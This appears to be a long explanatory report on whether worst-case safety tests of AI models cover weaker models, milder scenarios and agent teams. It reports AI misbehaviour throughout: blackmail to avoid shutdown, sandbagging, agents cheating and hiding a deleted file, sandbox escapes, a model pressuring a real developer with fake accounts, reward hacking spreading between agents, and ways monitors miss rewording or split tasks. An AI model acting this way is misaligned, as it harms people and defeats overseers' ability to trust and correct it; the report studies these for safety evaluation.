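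Developers can instead set the threshold using whole harmless sessions. Alfano and colleagues chose a threshold that raised alarms in at most 5% of such sessions, many of which involved cybersecurity. In new sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful parts and flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions. It flagged only 0.56% of a separate set of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens.

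A second stage can remove most of the remaining false alarms, but usually loses the guarantee. An earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of real conversations. In a trial of its two-stage successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe sent about 5.5% of live traffic to the second stage, which cleared all but about one in 110 exchanges, leaving 0.05% of traffic flagged. If the second stage could never clear an exchange, the probe's alarms would be permanent, but the system would block 5.5% of traffic.

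### Changes that are not additions

The guarantee doesn't cover rewording a request or removing part of it. The new request doesn't contain the original, so the monitor needs a separate test on it.

Designers can sometimes extend the order to cover particular replacements. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of a program that can use either of two equivalent system functions. An attacker can lower the count of one by switching to the other, but their combined count stays the same, so a monotone detector that uses the combined count is protected against this replacement. Natural language allows far more replacements than anyone could list.

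The guarantee also doesn't cover a harmful task split into steps that look harmless on their own. A monitor that scores short windows separately may find nothing wrong in any of them. OpenAI makes a related argument that safety for long-running AI agents requires asking what outcome a sequence of actions is working toward, as well as whether each action is allowed. To judge that outcome, a monitor has to read the steps together, and further context may then rightly lower its score. For example, a scan of a company's network may look like preparation for an attack until a later message shows that the company ordered it. A monotone monitor can't lower its score when that message arrives.

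## Does testing the strongest version of a model cover the weaker ones?

If an AI model can't carry out a harmful task even with every safeguard removed, nobody needs a monitor to stop it. Developers therefore test for dangerous abilities on a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. They also use prompting, tools, extra computation or further training to bring out the most the model can do, which is called *elicitation*. If this version fails at the task, they conclude that no released version can do it.

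Here the inputs are versions of a model, where a version includes its tools, instructions and computing budget. One version lies above another if it can do everything the other can. If a version cannot do the task, then neither can any version below it, so "cannot do the task" is a downward-closed property. The fully elicited version is supposed to be the hardest input.

### Three premises

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, call this an *inability argument*. It has three premises:

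1. The tested version is at least as capable as every version that users could reach.
2. The harm that a version could do rises with its capability.
3. A version that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real one.

The first premise covers more than the developer's own product. Users may connect a model to new tools or let it try a task hundreds of times, and if they can download its weights, they can retrain it.

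The second premise holds for what a model is able to do, but not for how well its safeguards work. Suppose a company sells a large model and a less capable small one. If the large model is safe because it can't plan an attack, the small one can't plan one either. But if the large model could plan an attack and a filter blocks the request, the small model needs an equally effective filter. The premise also doesn't cover what a model tends to do without being asked, which doesn't necessarily rise or fall with its capability.

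The third premise is needed because evaluators can't test a model by letting it attack a real power station. They instead use *proxy tasks*, which are safe to run and require similar skills.

### Training an open model to be dangerous

The first premise is hardest to satisfy when anyone can download the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make the open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before releasing it in August 2025. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a model like it from scratch.

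Their method, *malicious fine-tuning*, used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers its trainers want. Rewarding answers to unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero. For biology, they also trained the model to use a web browser and gave it expert data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 *capture-the-flag* challenges, where the solver must break into a system to find hidden text.

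No single version was strongest at everything. The researchers trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity, so the two together served as a small covering set. OpenAI also tracks a third risk, AI that improves itself, but the researchers didn't train for it because they judged gpt-oss far from dangerous in that area.

The comparison model was o3, a more capable OpenAI model whose weights were not public. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

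- *Biology.* The fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on a test of practical know-how and below it on OpenAI's other three tests. On four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two were about equal on average.
- *Cybersecurity.* Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on the capture-the-flag challenges. In five simulated networks, all the models failed every time unless they received hints.

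The argument for release was therefore that fine-tuned gpt-oss was roughly no more capable than o3, and that o3 was not capable enough to be highly dangerous. The first claim is only approximate, because fine-tuned gpt-oss had one higher score and an average can hide other higher scores. The simulated networks add little to the comparison because both models failed every time, so the results don't show which was closer to succeeding.

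Wallace and colleagues also tried to improve the cybersecurity model's performance. They trained it on successful solutions by a precursor of o3, and had it propose several next steps and pick the best. None of these methods improved performance by more than four percentage points. They still list reasons why a determined attacker might do better: their training data were small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, their tools were simple, and they didn't restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

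An attacker can keep trying after the release, using methods that didn't exist in 2025. A later and stronger model could write better training examples for gpt-oss, or plan an attack and give gpt-oss the simpler steps. The 2025 experiments don't cover such combinations. However, an attacker who has the stronger model gains less from gpt-oss.

The researchers considered this second question too, and found that gpt-oss added little to what other open models already offered. This was so even though they hadn't fine-tuned the other models to be dangerous, which made those models look weaker than they were. But they warn that a series of releases, each adding only a little, could still bring open models to a dangerous level. Open models have also been catching up with the best closed models. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, they trailed by 6 to 10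 months in its 2025 cyber evaluations, and by less in later ones.

### From proxy tasks to real attacks

Goemans and colleagues describe how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer lists ways the model could help an attacker, chooses proxy tasks for each, and shows that the model performs too poorly on them to be useful.

They advise developers to examine at least the easiest ways of causing harm, meaning those that need the least sophisticated abilities. The safety claim is most likely to fail on these, because a model that can't help with them probably can't help with anything more demanding. But this assumes that tasks harder for people are also harder for models, which isn't always true. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for example, OpenAI's model solved 39% of the hard cyber challenges but only 30% of the medium ones.

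The template's worked example is about someone with technical skills but no security training who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer must show that the model doesn't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one on finding weaknesses and one on exploiting them.

To interpret a score, evaluators need to know how people do on the same tasks. Suppose that, with only a search engine, non-experts solve 10% of the tasks and apprentices solve 30%. If non-experts using the model solve 12%, that supports the claim that the model can't raise them to apprentice level, but if they solve 35%, the claim is false.

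The third premise holds only if anyone capable of the real attack could also do the proxy task. The proxy task can be much easier than the attack. Wallace and colleagues, for example, take a low score on their cyber tests as strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need to attack on its own, but they don't take a high score as proof that it is highly dangerous.

A model can fail the proxy and still be useful to an attacker. It may fail when working alone but succeed when a person corrects its mistakes, so Goemans and colleagues call for tests with human users as well as automated ones. Skills that look harmless in separate tests may become more dangerous when combined. A company that wants to release its model also has a reason to choose tasks that the model does badly on.

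New kinds of attack are a harder problem, because nobody can write a proxy task for an attack that nobody has thought of. The template relies on watching for new attacks after release and withdrawing the model if necessary, but a developer can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

### When the strongest version succeeds

The institute tested two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off and published the results in December 2026 as *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. The target was Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design had gone through a security review. The designers had not planted any route for an attacker to find.

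| Model | Completed runs | Runs that compromised the network |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | All attempts | 0 |

A fault in the testing equipment stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

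Switching off the safeguards made the model more dangerous than the public version, and leaving out the defenders made the network easier to attack than many real ones. Both choices suit an inability argument, because a model that failed under these conditions would be even less likely to succeed with safeguards on and defenders present. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are therefore evidence that it would also fail under those harder conditions.

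A success by the strongest version, unlike a failure, doesn't show how weaker versions would do. The two Astra models can compromise this network, but the test doesn't show whether a member of the public could get them to do it, or whether they could do it unnoticed. Similarly, a lift cable that snaps at 1.25 times its rated load might have held at the rated load.

After such a result, a developer can no longer rely on the model being unable to cause harm. OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" this level and that it had scaled up testing of its safeguards. The public version's safety then depends on those safeguards, and evaluators must test them on each version that has them.

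### When one model's assessment stands in for another's

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. They can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* presents the code and its signatories, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The code's safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), allows the assessment of one model to replace part of the assessment of another.

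The first model must be a *safe reference model* for the risk in question, such as cyberattacks. It has to meet three criteria:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
2. The company knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The chapter assumes this for a company's own models.
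3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The second model counts as *similarly safe or safer* for that risk if it meets three more:

1. The company doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the second model could cause the harm.
2. Its scores on relevant, up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard small increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
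3. No known difference between the models, for example in their tendencies or safeguards, could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect an increase.

A company can then skip the tests by independent outside evaluators otherwise required before release, and it needn't give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company also needn't update its report every six months. It must still explain in the report how both models meet the criteria.

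The talk *The EU Code of Practice*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company releasing Anthropic's large, medium and small models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, at the same time. If the company shows that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet and Haiku similar safeguards, it has little left to do for the two smaller models.

In the terms used for lifts and databases, the second criterion for the new model gives the order, and the reference model is the harder input. The other two criteria deal with what benchmark scores leave out, which matters for a pair like o3 and gpt-oss. Even if gpt-oss scored lower on every benchmark, its users can download it and train away its refusals, which users of o3 can't do. The chapter lists a model's release strategy among the possible sources of risk, so a company couldn't ignore this difference.

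The rule is weaker than a certificate in three ways. A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think it unsafe. Lightweight benchmarks are proxies and have the same difficulties as capture-the-flag challenges. And a difference the company doesn't know about can't disqualify the second model.

Small tolerances could also add up. If each new model could score one point more than the last and still count as equally safe, the tenth new model could score ten points above the original. The requirement for a full assessment prevents this, provided that a model which used the exemptions doesn't count as having completed one.

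If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped for the second model.

### Why every capability must be compared

The word "all" in the criterion about scores is essential. Suppose two models have the following scores out of 100:

| Model | Finding weaknesses | Exploiting weaknesses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
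| A | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 50 | 60 |

Neither model covers the other. An attack might require at least 60 points for finding weaknesses and 45 for exploiting them. Model B can carry it out but A can't, so even a correct assessment that A is harmless wouldn't hold for B. Another attack might require 75 points for finding weaknesses and only 30 for exploiting them, which only A could carry out. A rule that compared averages would wrongly treat the two models as interchangeable.

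The company must assess both models or find a reference model with scores of at least 80 and 50. Even assessing A and B separately doesn't cover an attacker who uses A to find a weakness and B to exploit it, which is equivalent to having a model with scores of 80 and 50.

The code compares models one risk at a time, which makes the rule easier to satisfy. If the two columns measured cyber and biological abilities instead, A could be the reference for B's cyber risk, and the company would need a different reference only for B's biological risk.

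Adding benchmarks makes the comparison more thorough but harder to pass. If two models were equally likely to come out ahead on each of ten benchmarks, independently and without ties, one or the other would lead on all ten only about once in 500 cases. In practice, a model that scores higher on one benchmark tends to score higher on others, so one model leads on all of them more often than this. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges and on a test of complete attacks, but neither solved any of the most difficult "elite" challenges.

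Another provision, in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, exempts a model from the rules on protecting its weights from theft if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain nothing new, which follows only if the downloadable model is at least as good at everything that matters. If anyone could download A, someone who stole B would still get a model that scores 10 points higher at exploiting weaknesses.

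### How far elicitation falls short

For any given model, some combination of tools, prompts, training and computing budget brings out its best performance. Let S be all the set-ups that users could reach, and T the ones that evaluators tried. If T is part of S, then

best score in T ≤ best score in S

so an evaluation gives a lower bound on what the model can do. Trying more set-ups can raise this bound, but an inability argument needs an upper bound, and no number of failed attempts provides one without a further assumption.

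The gap can be very large when evaluators leave out an obvious step. On a set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the 20% that Wallace and colleagues give as the expert baseline. Testing only the released version would have given no information about the model's knowledge.

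Test results also depend on the computing budget. The UK AI Security Institute's February 2026 estimate of the length of cyber tasks that models could complete assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps, the institute let models use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many. A finding that a model can't do a task therefore often means that it can't do it within a certain budget.

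Repeated attempts have a similar effect. A model with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 90% chance of failing ten times in a row, but a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and estimated that fine-tuned gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. They point out that an attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would risk discovery by making hundreds of attempts on a live system.

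A model can also change after the test. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of its ten runs. A later version completed it in six out of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, chance could explain that difference. But the later version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed that attack at all. An assessment of the early version would not have covered the later one, although both had the same name. The EU code requires a new report if further training, new tools or more computation materially change what a model can do.

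Finally, a model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Goemans and colleagues treated this as hypothetical in 2024 and suggested fine-tuning as a check, since training on successful solutions may bring out an ability the model was hiding. They added that the check can fail if the solutions don't suit the way the model would solve the task.

The EU code addresses this by setting a standard for the effort. Evaluators must match the skill of the attackers they are concerned about and the tools the model is likely to have in use. They must also take steps against sandbagging and have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code's guideline for most evaluations is at least 20 working days. These requirements lead evaluators to try more set-ups, but they don't show that the best one is among them.

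### What a safety margin can absorb

Goemans and colleagues reply that developers needn't find a model's exact maximum if they set the danger threshold low enough. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 60 points, and elicitation understates its score by at most 15. The developer can then require a measured score below 45. A model that scores 40 could reach at most 55, so it would be safe even with the best elicitation. The EU code likewise requires a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation, later improvements and the accuracy of similar past assessments.

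The drawback is that some safe models fail. A model that scores 50 and could never exceed 55 would be harmless, but the developer would have to treat it as dangerous.

The argument is valid if the 15 points are an upper limit, which the test can't establish. Developers can look at how much earlier models gained from new techniques after their first evaluation. These records give a reasonable margin for gradual improvements of the same kind, but are little help in estimating the gain from a new technique that works much better than previous ones. A margin set for gpt-oss before anyone removed its refusals would have had to exceed 20 points on the biology questions.

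Margins are also hard to apply to tasks scored only as pass or fail. A model that never completes a simulated attack scores zero whether it stops one step from the end or can't start. Counting completed steps helps distinguish these cases. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, an average of 16, so a developer could set the limit well below 32.

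Developers can justify a margin more directly for computing budgets. An attacker with more tokens can always leave some unused, so a larger budget never lowers the best result they can get. If attackers can use 10 million tokens per attempt, an evaluation at 100 million leaves a tenfold margin. Prompts, tools and training methods have no similar ordering, and evaluators can't name a best choice in advance.

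## Where do language models break the expected ordering?

Experiments have found exceptions to three orderings that many conclusions about language models rely on: a model that answers hard questions should also answer easier ones, more reasoning should make an answer more accurate, and a model that behaves well under extreme temptation should behave well in ordinary use. If these orderings held exactly, a few well-chosen tests could cover many other cases.

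A language model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so the relevant output is usually a rate, such as how often the model solves a task or misbehaves. A worst-case test works only if this rate never gets worse as the inputs become easier.

### Solving hard tasks and missing easier ones

In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues studied several families of models. Questions that people found easy were generally easy for the models too. But even when models were made larger and trained to follow instructions, there was no range of easy questions on which they made no mistakes, or on which people reliably noticed the mistakes. The researchers later collected dozens of examples of similar problems in newer models, including o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. These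 examples show that the expected ordering can reverse, but not how often it does.

Results from 2026 show the same kind of reversal. Irregular gave two OpenAI models cyber challenges at four levels of difficulty:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14% | 15% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 30% | 39% | 0% |

Astra's average success rate was 39% on hard challenges and 30% on medium ones. Unless chance produced the difference, at least one hard challenge was easier for Astra than some medium one. If every medium challenge had been at least as easy as every hard one, its average on the medium challenges would have been at least 39%. The slight rise in Sol's success rate from easy to hard challenges is more likely to be due to chance.

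The difficulty labels form a valid order, so the first condition for a single worst-case test holds. The second condition fails because success on a harder challenge doesn't guarantee success on easier ones. Irregular could re-sort the challenges by Astra's own results, but it would have to run them all first.

Model size is also an unreliable guide to which model will perform worst. A contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) explains that larger models can use their extra capacity to imitate undesirable patterns or follow misleading clues. On some tasks, accuracy falls as models grow and then rises again, so testing only the smallest and largest models would miss the dip.

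*The Smarter AI Gets, the Less You Can Trust It*, by theslowai, summarises a study in which larger models became more consistent on simple questions but less consistent on the hardest ones.

### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

A language model given a larger computing budget can reach a worse answer if it spends the budget on longer reasoning, whereas an attacker can leave part of a larger budget unused.

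Gema and colleagues tested this with very simple questions. A typical prompt begins "You have an apple and an orange" and ends with the question of how many fruits you have. In between, the researchers put one to five irrelevant passages, either statements about probability or pieces of Python code. The answer was always 2. They used 2,500 questions with each kind of distraction.

The experiments varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. Some prompted the models for a particular amount, such as 1,024 or 4,096 tokens. Others let each model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to every question, and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones.

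| Model | Longer reasoning, probability statements | Longer reasoning, Python code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% with a set amount |
| DeepSeek R1 | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions when the model chose the length | No significant change |
| OpenAI o3 | Stable with a set amount, slight fall when the model chose | Rose with a set amount |

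The fall for DeepSeek R1 may exaggerate the harm done by reasoning, because a model may write more when it is already making an error. R1 didn't show this fall when the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves. Claude Opus 4's performance fell either way, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning did harm. Its written reasoning often included the simple answer as a possibility, then returned to the distractions.

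On logic puzzles, the order was even less regular. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, then fell, then rose again as the amount increased. OpenAI's o3 clearly benefited from longer reasoning only on the largest puzzles, which had eight-by-eight grids. These were also the only puzzles without distracting clues, so they were not harder than the smaller ones in every respect.

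Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. Adding a few examples of students with known grades to the prompt largely corrected this.

Longer reasoning can also change how a model answers questions about its own conduct. In one set of multiple-choice questions, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning got longer. For o3 the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek R1 it stayed at about 71–72%. Most of the other safety questions showed little or no trend. The answers are weak evidence of what a model would do, because the situations were imagined and the model often expressed doubt that its stated preference was real. But they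 show that results from a test with short reasoning may not hold when the model reasons for longer.

The second condition fails here because accuracy can rise or fall as reasoning gets longer. The third often fails too, because no single length is worst for every task and model.

Training can change whether longer reasoning helps a model. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model for audio questions whose performance collapsed when it reasoned for longer. After the researchers rewarded good reasoning as well as correct answers, longer reasoning helped. Adding a penalty for needless reasoning raised the best accuracy from 76.5% to 77.1%, which the model reached with about 35 to 40 tokens. The results from 2025 may therefore not hold for models trained since then, but even for this improved model, more reasoning stopped helping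 beyond a certain length.

### Irrelevant text and changed wording

It seems that adding irrelevant text to a question can only make it harder. If so, the original question would be the easiest version, and a model that succeeds on a version with many distractions would also succeed on every version with fewer.

In the counting experiments, more distractions generally lowered accuracy. But Gema and colleagues also wrote 812 simple questions that resembled famous puzzles. One mentions a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, yet the models often recognised the birthday paradox and tried to apply its complicated solution.

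With these questions, adding distractions tended to raise accuracy when the researchers set the amount of reasoning, most strongly for o3. The added text made the famous puzzle harder to recognise, so the model focused more on the actual question. Irrelevant text therefore makes some questions harder and others easier, so the second condition fails for some questions whichever way the tester orders the two versions. Adding Wikipedia passages likewise changed the safety classifiers' verdicts in both directions.

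Changing names or wording should have no effect. If two questions differ only in whether they are about Ann or Bob, they are equally hard, so the order treats them as tied. A downward-closed property must then hold on both or on neither. A compiler can guarantee this for a generic function, but nothing guarantees it for a language model.

The follow-up by Zhou and colleagues includes examples in which newer models answered differently depending on the request's wording. One such pair of wordings is enough to break the second condition for all the wordings the tester had treated as equivalent. The tester could stop assuming that different wordings are tied, but would then have to test each one separately.

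### Stronger models don't always behave worse

An order based on what models can do need not match how they tend to behave.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

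| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise enough that neighbouring models may be in the wrong order. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to come from this imprecision.

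GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, although it was capable enough to compromise the Zero Energy network every time. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost 80 times as often. Someone who tested only Astra, assuming that the most capable model would also behave worst, might wrongly conclude that no weaker model cheats in more than 0.8% of runs.

Anthropic tested how often Claude models used credentials or files from outside a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to contain them, after testers had deliberately weakened it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and the newer Mythos 5.2 in 3.1% (Help Net Security, November 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls Mythos 5.2 the world's most powerful model, so here too the stronger model behaved better.

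Better behaviour doesn't reliably follow from greater capability either. The UK AI Security Institute looked for cheating in 475 runs of cyber tests for each model. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With this number of runs, chance could account for the differences. The true rates may be higher, because the institute's automated monitor can miss cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's conclusion that cheating depends substantially on training methods, including alignment training, and not only on raw capability.

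The second condition fails because good conduct does not carry over from stronger models to weaker ones. The third also fails if the tester wants a single worst model for all kinds of misconduct. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of *indirect prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. But they had cheated more often than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models, so the ranking depends on the behaviour measured.

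### When a model suspects a test

Evaluators often put models in extreme situations, for example by giving an agent both a reason to resist being replaced and the means to do so. An agent that behaves well there may still behave badly when the temptation is weaker, even though weaker temptation seems easier to resist. This is because an extreme situation may look artificial, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

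Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* measured how Claude Opus 4's behaviour differed when it said a situation was real and when it said it was being tested. The model managed email for a fictional company and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair, which gave it material for blackmail. In one version, the researchers told the model to consider whether the situation was real or a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being evaluated. The researchers didn't control what the model believed in each run, so something else may have influenced both its belief and its behaviour.

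A simple calculation shows how such a difference could reverse the expected order. Suppose the model recognises an extreme scenario as a test in 90% of runs. Using the rates from the study, it would resort to blackmail in

0.9 × 6.5% + 0.1 × 55.1% ≈ 11%

of runs. Now suppose that a milder scenario halves both rates but looks so ordinary that the model recognises the test in only 10% of runs. The result would be

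0.1 × 3.25% + 0.9 × 27.55% ≈ 25%.

The milder scenario would then produce more than twice as much blackmail, even though the temptation is weaker whatever the model believes.

Newer models very often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Only 4% of cases are left without this suspicion, so it is hard to compare the model's behaviour with and without it.

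A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting differently, so Anthropic examined the model's internal activity for signs that awareness of a test had influenced a specific choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema criticises the company for giving almost no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

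A model can also behave worse when it believes it is in a test. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge on a simulated network, with access to the real internet and the model's cyber safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

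Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar problems in models from other companies, although they were most marked in Mythos 5. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that the situation is simulated.

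Later models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If awareness explains much of the improvement, good test results may not carry over to ordinary use.

The second condition can fail when severity changes how realistic a scenario looks. The third is also hard to meet. In a lift inspection, a 600 kg weight pulls on the cable exactly as 600 kg of passengers would. The equivalent test for a model would be a real situation with real consequences, which evaluators can't deliberately run without risking the harm they want to prevent.

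A model that doesn't cheat on low-stakes tasks is not thereby certified for high-stakes ones, because the low-stakes tasks are the easier inputs. Cheating on them may still be a warning sign. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that it suggests worse trouble when the stakes are high. Faisal offers some support for this view, describing Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

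### Teams of agents

Developers mostly test agents one at a time, but companies increasingly use them in teams. If a single agent handles a whole task safely, one might expect a team of copies to be safe too, especially if they check each other's work.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. The agents in each team all used the same Anthropic model. One task was to write a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

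The two goals conflicted by design, so the agents had to choose which to favour. The 100 test patients included 28 cases, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. That alone would bring the average cost to $1,080 per patient, before adding $500 for each patient sent home.

In a second task, they built a program to recommend news articles. Limiting misinformation conflicted with attracting readers, because the most popular articles were mostly false. The table shows how far each team's safety score was below that of a single agent, in percentage points:

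| Model | Sepsis program | News program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the smallest gap on the news task and the largest on the sepsis task. A tester who saw only the news results would have had no warning of the large gap on sepsis. The second condition fails in two ways, because safe behaviour doesn't carry over from one agent to a team, and a small gap on one task doesn't carry over to another. Extra agents can make the outcome worse, just as adding a fourth machine lengthened Graham's schedule.

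Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents focused on their own parts of the program, so teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 percentage points higher than teams. After the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and attempted a repair, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This explanation worked less well for the news program.

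Mutual review and group chats did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written description of the safety requirements with a safety lead, an agent with authority to change any part of the program. With both in place, teams returned to the level of single agents on the sepsis task. On the news task, they came within a few points of single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, where teams remained 8 points behind.

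Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and a total of 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. If the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. If an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% still cheated.

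The effect persisted when the agents moved to a new problem with no record of earlier work. Of those that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A low cheating rate for an agent working alone therefore does not guarantee a low rate in a team.

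### Trends that hold on average

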